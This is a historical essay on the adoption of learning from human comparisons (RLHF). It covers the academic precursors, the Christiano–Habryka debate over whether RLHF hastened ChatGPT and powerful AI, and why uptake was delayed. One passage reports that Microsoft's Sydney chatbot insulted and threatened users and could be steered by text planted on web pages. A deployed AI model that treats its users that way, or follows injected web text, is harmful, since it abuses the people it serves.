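University researchers kept working on learning from comparisons for ordinary engineering reasons. At the Technical University of Darmstadt, Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann wanted robots that could learn without a hand-written reward, and Böhm and Gao's group wanted better summaries. Riad Akrour started his work at Inria, the French national institute for computing research, and continues it there. At Stanford, Dorsa Sadigh's group studied what drivers and robot users prefer.

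Berkeley is harder to classify. Lee and colleagues developed B-Pref there as a test for robot learning, but two of them, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, also belonged to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research centre that opened in 2016.

The safety teams relied on this academic work. Christiano and colleagues took their basic approach from Akrour's group, and DeepMind's 2018 agenda cites papers by Akrour, Fürnkranz, Wirth and Kreutzer. University researchers had already invented most of the method and would very probably have kept improving it. But they worked mainly with simulators and small text systems, and few could have trained a model the size of GPT-3 or paid for tens of thousands of careful comparisons.

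### Would somebody else have done it?

In 2023 Christiano defended his work against the charge that it had hastened dangerous AI by making language models more useful and profitable. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, challenged him in a long exchange. They disagreed about whether others would have developed RLHF, how much it contributed to ChatGPT, and how much ChatGPT sped up the field.

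Christiano thinks RLHF was bound to arrive. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast the same year, he called it very simple and described his own contribution as "mostly a case of acceleration". His main example of others who might have built it was Schulman's team. He thought their background would have led them to develop RLHF or something equally good once they turned to language models.

Habryka did not accept this as independent evidence, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if Christiano had argued forcefully against it. He wanted an example from a lab with no ties to Christiano's circle. The only lab he could find that had built a comparable system before ChatGPT was Anthropic, which he didn't count because many of its staff came from OpenAI. He put the time between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was almost two and a half years,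 which makes the absence of competitors more striking.

The author lists support him. Jeff Wu and Long Ouyang worked on OpenAI's 2020 summariser and then on WebGPT and InstructGPT. Amodei and Brown co-wrote the paper on Anthropic's assistant, and Irving co-wrote the one on Sparrow. So every major assistant trained with RLHF before ChatGPT involved somebody from OpenAI's earlier projects. Schulman himself co-wrote *Concrete Problems* and the InstructGPT paper.

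But few other organisations had a language model good enough to make the effort worthwhile. Google did, and its work on the chatbot LaMDA, published in January 2022, came fairly close to OpenAI's. Researchers trained the model to predict crowd workers' ratings and used the predictions to filter and rank its replies, but they did not use reinforcement learning. Böhm's group in Darmstadt had come even closer to OpenAI's method with a summariser published in 2019, the same year as OpenAI's first language results.

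It is therefore very unlikely that the idea depended on the safety teams, but its timing may well have. They started work on large language models before there was much commercial reason to, and nobody else had caught up by the end of 2022. Without them, RLHF could easily have come a year or more later, though nobody can test this. Christiano adds that a later version might have needed little special data, because a stronger language model could have predicted what people would prefer.

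### Could supervised training have produced ChatGPT?

Habryka initially called RLHF approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, overlooking ChatGPT's stronger underlying model and free chat page. Christiano thought these two changes mattered much more than RLHF, and that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect to RLHF. He pointed to the modest difference between text-davinci-002 and its RLHF-trained successor.

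Habryka replied that example dialogues covering everything a chatbot should avoid would be much harder to write. Earlier chatbots had embarrassed their makers by saying offensive things, and RLHF gave developers finer control over this. Christiano answered that example dialogues, if anything, specify the desired behaviour more precisely, though training on them works less well. He thought earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were far weaker. Another participant suggested that the two training methods might produce equally good answers most of the time but differ more in how often they produced terrible ones, which might matter most to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot.

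Schulman's view lies between theirs. He told Patel that a single round of training on human-written dialogues would not have been enough. Even excellent human answers are hard for a model to imitate exactly, because it may not be able to produce them. But he thought developers could have got "pretty close" with several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers and the model learned from the corrections. This would not have been easy, and he said it would have looked a bit more like reinforcement learning. By his account, then, ChatGPT needed people to correct the model's answers repeatedly, but it didn't need a reward model or PPO.

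In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing. The chatbot, known internally as Sydney, soon insulted and threatened some of its users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka argued that if Branwen was right, the best alternative to RLHF had produced a chatbot too erratic to be a viable product, and Microsoft would have to adopt RLHF to fix it.

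This is weak evidence. Branwen was guessing about the training. Sydney also read web pages, so people could influence its replies by planting text online, which they could not do with ChatGPT. Another participant blamed poor training data, noting that Sydney often repeated itself while text-davinci-002 and LaMDA did not, although neither used RLHF. Habryka found this explanation plausible but doubted it, and offered to bet that more supervised training alone would still leave much worse failures than ChatGPT's.

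Some of Sydney's behaviour may also have come from using an early, powerful model that nobody had yet learned to control. Microsoft later confirmed that the new Bing ran on GPT-4. Schulman recalled that OpenAI's own first fine-tuned versions of the model sometimes gave "pretty unhinged outputs", even though they came from the company's main reinforcement learning effort.

### How many weeks?

Habryka compared ChatGPT's effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI. Christiano found this implausibly large until it became clear that Habryka was counting all AI spending in 2023, including large technology companies' internal spending. Habryka put that total at $200 billion to $500 billion. He guessed that it could vary by half, depending on market conditions and which products succeeded, and that products accounted for about half of the variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. Ten billion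 dollars is 8 to 20 percent of that, a share he thought reasonable for the most successful AI product so far.

Christiano had objected that if every important event were counted this way, the effects would add up to far more than the whole variation in investment. He later pointed out a flaw in this objection. When independent causes combine, their squared effects add up, not the effects themselves. If total investment typically varies by $100 billion, 100 independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

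He accepted that ChatGPT might have increased investment by 2 to 5 percent, and guessed that this would bring forward powerful AI by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Allowing for other effects, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated a delay of eight to sixteen weeks. He thought that money attracted by ChatGPT would speed up progress three to five times as much as ordinary AI spending, because more of it would go directly towards general AI, and he also gave weight to the chance that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft.

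These numbers are guesses, and Habryka said he was hugely uncertain about his multiplier. They are also for the release of ChatGPT, not for RLHF. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, so his figures imply at least four to eight weeks for RLHF itself. Christiano guessed that all his work at OpenAI, on RLHF and early language models together, had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

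Even an accurate figure would not show whether the release did harm. Christiano said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the publicity around ChatGPT was probably bad on balance, but much less bad than speeding up AI in general. He thought that if ChatGPT had not alarmed the public and governments, GPT-4 or its successor probably would have, leaving less time to prepare for more dangerous systems.

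## Why did adoption take about a decade?

Eleven years passed between the first preference-based robot learners in 2011 and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Until Christiano and colleagues posted their paper in June 2017, a few university groups tried the method on small tasks, and nobody tried it with large neural networks. OpenAI then worked on it almost continuously until ChatGPT's release. The main questions are why nobody attempted a bigger version earlier, why OpenAI's work took more than five years to reach the public, and why so few other companies joined in.

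Six explanations seem plausible. Each should involve something that lasted through the delay and changed shortly before it ended, but most meet only one of these two conditions, if that.

### Hand-made features

Most early learning algorithms scored behaviour with a weighted sum of hand-chosen features. If relying on these features slowed adoption, learning from comparisons should have worked where good features were available, made little progress elsewhere, and spread once neural networks could learn their own features.

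Results in chess fit the first part of this prediction. Christian Wirth and Johannes Fürnkranz derived comparisons from database games in which commentators had marked strong moves, mistakes and which side stood better. The resulting program came close to a very good hand-written evaluation function. But according to a 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues, the best results required 2.12 million comparisons and 15 features designed in advance.

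But learners that could go beyond weighted sums existed well before 2017. Fürnkranz's group ranked actions with small neural networks, and in 2014 Gritsenko and Berenson fitted decision trees to people's rankings of robot motions. Other groups used kernels, which measure how similar two situations are and let a weighted sum follow curved patterns. In 2015 Andras Kupcsik and colleagues used a kernel to teach a real robot arm to hand a bottle to a person who was sitting, walking or running. Kernels become slow as the number of dimensions grows, so this worked only because a few numbers described the robot's policy.

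The strongest evidence against this explanation comes from the 2017 robot experiments themselves. The true rewards were second-degree polynomials of the robot's readings, and Christiano and colleagues note that a simpler reward model would have been enough for those tasks. They chose a neural network so that the same system could also learn behaviours like the backflip. A second-degree polynomial in n readings has

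n + n(n + 1)/2

weights, not counting the constant. The Half-Cheetah normally reports 17 readings, which gives 17 + 153 = 170 weights, and the pendulum learner of 2016 had already coped with 700 features. The Ant, with 111 readings, would have needed 6,327. Even the network was small, with two layers of 64 units, a size that researchers could already train in the early 1990s.

Training the policy was harder than learning the reward function. Akrour's and Wilson's learners searched directly for good policy weights, which according to Wirth and colleagues typically works for fewer than a hundred weights. The Atari policy network had about 1.7 million. So on the robot tasks, researchers mainly lacked a way to train large policies, and a more flexible reward function would have been little use without that. The need for a more flexible reward function better explains the delay on Atari, where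 the reward model also had to process raw screen images.

Researchers also kept using hand-made features long after deep networks arrived. In 2021 Katz and colleagues still described the state of the art in robot preference learning as rewards that were linear in hand-coded features. A reward with few weights can be learned from few answers, and a person can read it. Katz and colleagues kept their four hand-coded features partly for that reason. But their network, with 100 hidden units, learned a useful fifth feature from only 70 of each driver's answers, with another 30 used to pick the best version. Researchers used linear rewards partly by choice, so this explains less of the first delay than it seems to.

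### Tasks that already had a reward

Reinforcement learning's best-known successes before 2017 were in games, where the score can serve as the reward. Christiano and colleagues open their paper with this point, citing DeepMind's work on Atari and Go. A researcher whose task already supplies a reward has little reason to learn one from people. When results are measured by the task's own reward, learning another looks like extra work for a slightly worse result.

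As one would expect, even researchers who cared about preferences mostly tested their methods on tasks with known rewards. Wirth and colleagues found that, apart from a few studies of robots, board games and dialogue, almost all used standard exercises such as the mountain car and computed the comparisons from the known reward. Researchers also made their own changes to the exercises, such as adding noise or removing the conditions that end a run, so two papers on the same task usually couldn't be compared. That made it hard to show outsiders that the methods were improving. B-Pref, designed as a common test, appeared only in 2021.

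Games and simulators with built-in rewards reduced interest in learning from people, but they also helped to end the first delay. Researchers used them to develop deep reinforcement learning more quickly, and Christiano's team could then reuse both the tasks and the algorithms, which made learning from people practical.

Automatic scores had a similar effect on language research. Translation and summarisation researchers could train their systems on BLEU and ROUGE, which were easy to compute, and Böhm's group did not show how poorly ROUGE matched people's opinions of individual summaries until 2019. This may help explain why language groups outside OpenAI were slow to collect human comparisons. At OpenAI, Christiano had wanted to use comparisons for text since 2017, so automatic scores can't explain the pace there.

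### The price of a judgment

Christiano says most of the machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical. Many safety researchers agreed. He thinks much of the earlier safety work was necessary only if learning from people would take far too many judgments.

He wrote this in 2023 to defend his own research, relying on his memory of private conversations. But published statements from 2017 are consistent with his account. Wirth and colleagues called human labour "usually quite expensive", and Christiano and colleagues considered it prohibitively expensive for people to reward a deep learning agent directly.

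The sceptics were right about direct rewards. An Atari agent trained for 50 million steps, which is about 926 hours of play at 15 steps a second. Paying somebody the US minimum wage to watch and reward all of it would have cost about $6,700 per run, whereas the comparisons took around five hours. A reward model was the obvious way to save money, and both TAMER and Akrour's programs had used one, but nobody knew how many human answers a deep network would need. Image classifiers of the time commonly learned from about a million labelled pictures, so there was good reason to doubt that a few hundred comparisons would be enough.

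The effort of collecting human judgments was probably not the only obstacle, since the method did not spread early even where judgments were easy to get. The chess commentators had annotated their games for other reasons, and search engines collected millions of clicks, but neither led to large-scale reinforcement learning. Small tasks also required few judgments. The best early learners typically needed 5 to 40 comparisons on the standard exercises, which would take less than an hour even at a minute each.

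The belief that human answers were too expensive probably discouraged larger attempts. It is hard to tell how much it mattered, because the tools for a larger attempt only appeared around 2015, and a single set of experiments then showed both that the tools worked and that the answers were affordable.

After June 2017, anyone who had read the paper should have dropped the objection. A different version of it applied to language tasks, because reading and judging a summary takes much longer than watching a two-second clip, and OpenAI had to recruit, train and check its labellers. This slowed the work, but it doesn't explain why other companies didn't take it up. About 40 contractors supplied the judgments for InstructGPT, and any large technology company could have hired as many.

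### Did researchers read one another?

Researchers in robotics, web search, product recommendation and later translation worked on learning from comparisons, and these fields publish in different places. If they had ignored each other, they would have cited only work from their own field and kept reinventing the same ideas.

The reference lists mostly show that these researchers knew of one another's work. Christiano and colleagues cite Akrour's papers of 2011, 2012 and 2014, work by Wilson, Fürnkranz and Wirth, and an early use of preferences in dialogue. Wirth and colleagues submitted their survey in December 2016, and their revision the following November included the new experiments. They recommended deep reinforcement learning as a route to more complex policies, and thanked Stefan Riezler, who worked with Kreutzer on translation, for discussions that had influenced the survey.

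Christiano and colleagues cite neither the duelling bandit papers nor Viappiani and Boutilier. But they do cite APRIL, which borrowed its way of valuing questions from Viappiani and Boutilier, so they knew the idea and left it for later.

Akrour's career also counts against this explanation. He finished his doctorate on preference-based reinforcement learning in 2014, then spent more than six years at Darmstadt working on other questions in reinforcement learning and robotics, as he recounted in 2024. He also co-wrote the 2017 survey during that time. Few people can have known both subjects better, and he didn't scale the method up either. The field's small size probably mattered more, since one researcher's change of topic removed a good part of it.

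The communities seem to have had less contact after 2017. In December 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues named the 2017 survey as the last one comparable to theirs, so no similar overview had appeared in the six years during which the method moved from games to chatbots. In his talk, Akrour treats preference-based reinforcement learning and RLHF as two names for the same method, then sets language models aside. But poor communication can't explain the second delay. DeepMind researchers co-wrote the 2017 paper, yet DeepMind didn't publish Sparrow, its own chatbot trained this way, until 2022.

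### What citations can show

Yearly citation counts for the 2017 paper would help distinguish between the explanations. A steady rise from 2017 would suggest that researchers noticed the method early but were waiting for something else, while a sudden rise in 2023 would suggest that most of them had overlooked it.

Paper Digest, a website that uses citations to rank research papers by influence, placed the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues 15th among the nearly 700 papers at NeurIPS 2017, a leading machine learning conference. This ranking is less informative because it covers the whole period up to March 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release, and can't be used to tell how many people were reading the paper in 2018 or 2019.

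In citation research, a "sleeping beauty" is a paper that attracts little notice for years and is then suddenly cited a great deal. If researchers rediscovered the older work after ChatGPT, papers such as APRIL should show this pattern. But flat citation counts would be hard to interpret, since someone who learns the method from the 2017 paper will probably cite only that paper. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation," in which an idea becomes so familiar through later work that people no longer cite its source.

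A more basic problem is that citation totals may not reflect a paper's importance. Riedel and Deibel, in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, collected counts for several hundred papers on the safety of very powerful AI and warned against reading much into them. They argue that citations at best measure how much people discuss a paper, which is as poor a guide to its importance as the most popular topics on Twitter. They add that papers on the edge of the safety field can dominate the rankings because they have a wider audience. Robotics researchers, safety researchers and chatbot developers all have reasons to cite the 2017 paper, for example, and finding out how many citations came from each group would require reading the citing papers.

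### Nobody needed it yet

Two explanations for the second delay are more likely. First, perhaps no product needed the method until companies had general-purpose language models to sell. If so, companies should have ignored the method before such models were on the market and adopted it soon afterwards.

OpenAI's timetable fits the view that adoption depended on commercial demand. The company began offering GPT-3 to developers in June 2020, released an early instruction-following model seven months later, and made such models the default a year after that. No comparable release followed the 2017 paper, because there was no market for a simulated robot that could do a backflip or for better players of old Atari games.

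Some existing products did depend on people's preferences, but they didn't need reinforcement learning. To find out which of two rankings people prefer, a search engine can show them both, as the bandit researchers did. It doesn't have to work out a long series of actions first.

This explanation fits conversational assistants less well. Apple launched Siri in 2011 and Amazon launched Alexa in 2014, so companies had commercial reasons to want better assistants years before GPT-3. In 2012 Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami trained a dialogue system using preferences derived from numerical ratings, and Wirth and colleagues report that it did better than both ordinary and inverse reinforcement learning. But the assistants of the time relied heavily on replies that people had written in advance. Learning from comparisons could help such a system choose among its replies, though it couldn't make the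 system write good new ones.

The lack of commercial interest may also have sustained itself. Oliver Habryka recalls, though he says he may be misremembering the details, that before ChatGPT Christiano argued that a lack of RLHF was unlikely to be holding back commercial AI, because if it were, more companies would have been working on it. That argument is reasonable when many firms understand a technique well enough to judge its value. But in 2021 hardly any firm outside OpenAI's circle had a language model good enough to test RLHF on, so their inactivity was weak evidence about its commercial value.

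### The models were too weak

The other possible explanation is that RLHF needed better language models than anyone had, which almost certainly accounts for part of the second delay. Christiano's first attempt with language, in 2017, used an older type of network and did not look worth scaling up. By coincidence, Google researchers posted the paper that introduced the transformer on 12 June 2017, the same day as the paper on the comparison experiments. No transformer as fluent as GPT-2 appeared until 2019, the year OpenAI published its first RLHF results on language.

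Model size explains less of the delay after 2019. By then, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters had learned to write in a chosen tone from 5,000 comparisons. Labellers later preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to the full GPT-3, even though it had 1.3 billion parameters, slightly fewer than the largest GPT-2. This shows that the method could produce a useful assistant without an enormous model. OpenAI still may not have been able to build InstructGPT in 2019, because the small model had trained on far more text than GPT-2, it learned from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, and many of its training instructions came from GPT-3's customers.

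Christiano's remark about having misjudged the necessary scale by two orders of magnitude does not contradict this, because it concerns debate and the other methods that were supposed to follow RLHF. Most of those did not work well even with GPT-3. He had expected Curie to be large enough, and outside estimates put that model at about 7 billion parameters. If he was counting parameters, the follow-up methods needed around 700 billion, four times as many as GPT-3 had. That explains why safety researchers had to wait for results from their more ambitious plans, although plain RLHF was already working on much smaller models.

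The record of other laboratories is a better test of whether they were waiting for a good model. DeepMind and Anthropic both adopted RLHF within about a year of having a suitable one. DeepMind had known the method since 2017 and published Sparrow nine months after announcing Gopher, its first very large language model, in December 2021. Anthropic, founded in 2021, described its assistant in April 2022. Google was the exception, announcing LaMDA in May 2021 but training it without reinforcement learning. A capable model made the method worth using, but companies still had to decide to use it.

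Neither explanation accounts for the final 29 months, between GPT-3's release to developers and ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI spent part of that time collecting realistic instructions from customers. It also seems to have lost some time because it didn't recognize the value of its chat model, which was only a side project for much of 2022.

### How early could it have happened?

The table lists the main things that the researchers needed and when each became available.

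| Ingredient | Year | What it was needed for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry formula | 1952 | Turning comparisons into scores |
| Robot learners trained on an expert's rankings | 2011 | The basic loop |
| MuJoCo and the Atari test suite | 2012–13 | Cheap, repeatable experience |
| DQN, a deep network that learns Atari games from the screen | 2013 | Large policies for games |
| TRPO, a stable way to train policy networks | 2015 | Large policies for simulated robots |
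| Transformer | 2017 | Large language models |
| GPT, OpenAI's first pretrained transformer | 2018 | A starting point for text |
| GPT-3, available to developers | 2020 | General instructions and customers |

Somebody at DeepMind could in principle have attached a reward model to DQN at the end of 2013. Christiano's team later preferred policy gradient methods because the reward changes during training, but Ibarz and colleagues got good results on several games with an algorithm derived from DQN, so the idea might have worked. It would have been risky, because DQN was brand new, few people outside DeepMind could run it, and a second network whose output kept changing would have made failures very hard to diagnose.

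By the end of 2015, researchers had almost everything they needed for the 2017 robot experiments. TRPO, the algorithm that trained the robots, had been published, and so had the simulator. The reward model for those tasks was tiny, and contractors were as easy to hire as they were two years later. Only evidence that such algorithms could cope with a changing reward was missing. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon provided it in 2016 with an imitation method whose reward also changes during training. In the same year, Chelsea Finn and colleagues extended inverse reinforcement learning to deep networks. Within about two years of TRPO, several groups were scaling up different ways of learning from people, which suggests that the timing depended largely on better training algorithms. Scepticism about cost, or a lack of interested researchers, may have delayed the work by a year or two.

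Christiano had hoped to finish a language version in 2018, and that might have been possible. The first GPT appeared that June, with 117 million parameters. It is unclear whether training on human comparisons would have improved it, because the smallest model in OpenAI's 2019 experiments was more than six times as large. Finishing in 2018 would have saved about a year at best.

The last technical requirement for a general assistant, a broadly capable pretrained model, was met in 2020. An earlier success with robots would probably not have changed that date, because the teams building large language models were not waiting for a reward-learning method. It would have given researchers more time to learn how to collect good comparisons, which OpenAI learned only after at least one unsuccessful attempt at summarisation. With that experience and a stronger belief in the product, OpenAI could perhaps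 have released something like ChatGPT in 2021, but a release before 2020 is much harder to imagine.
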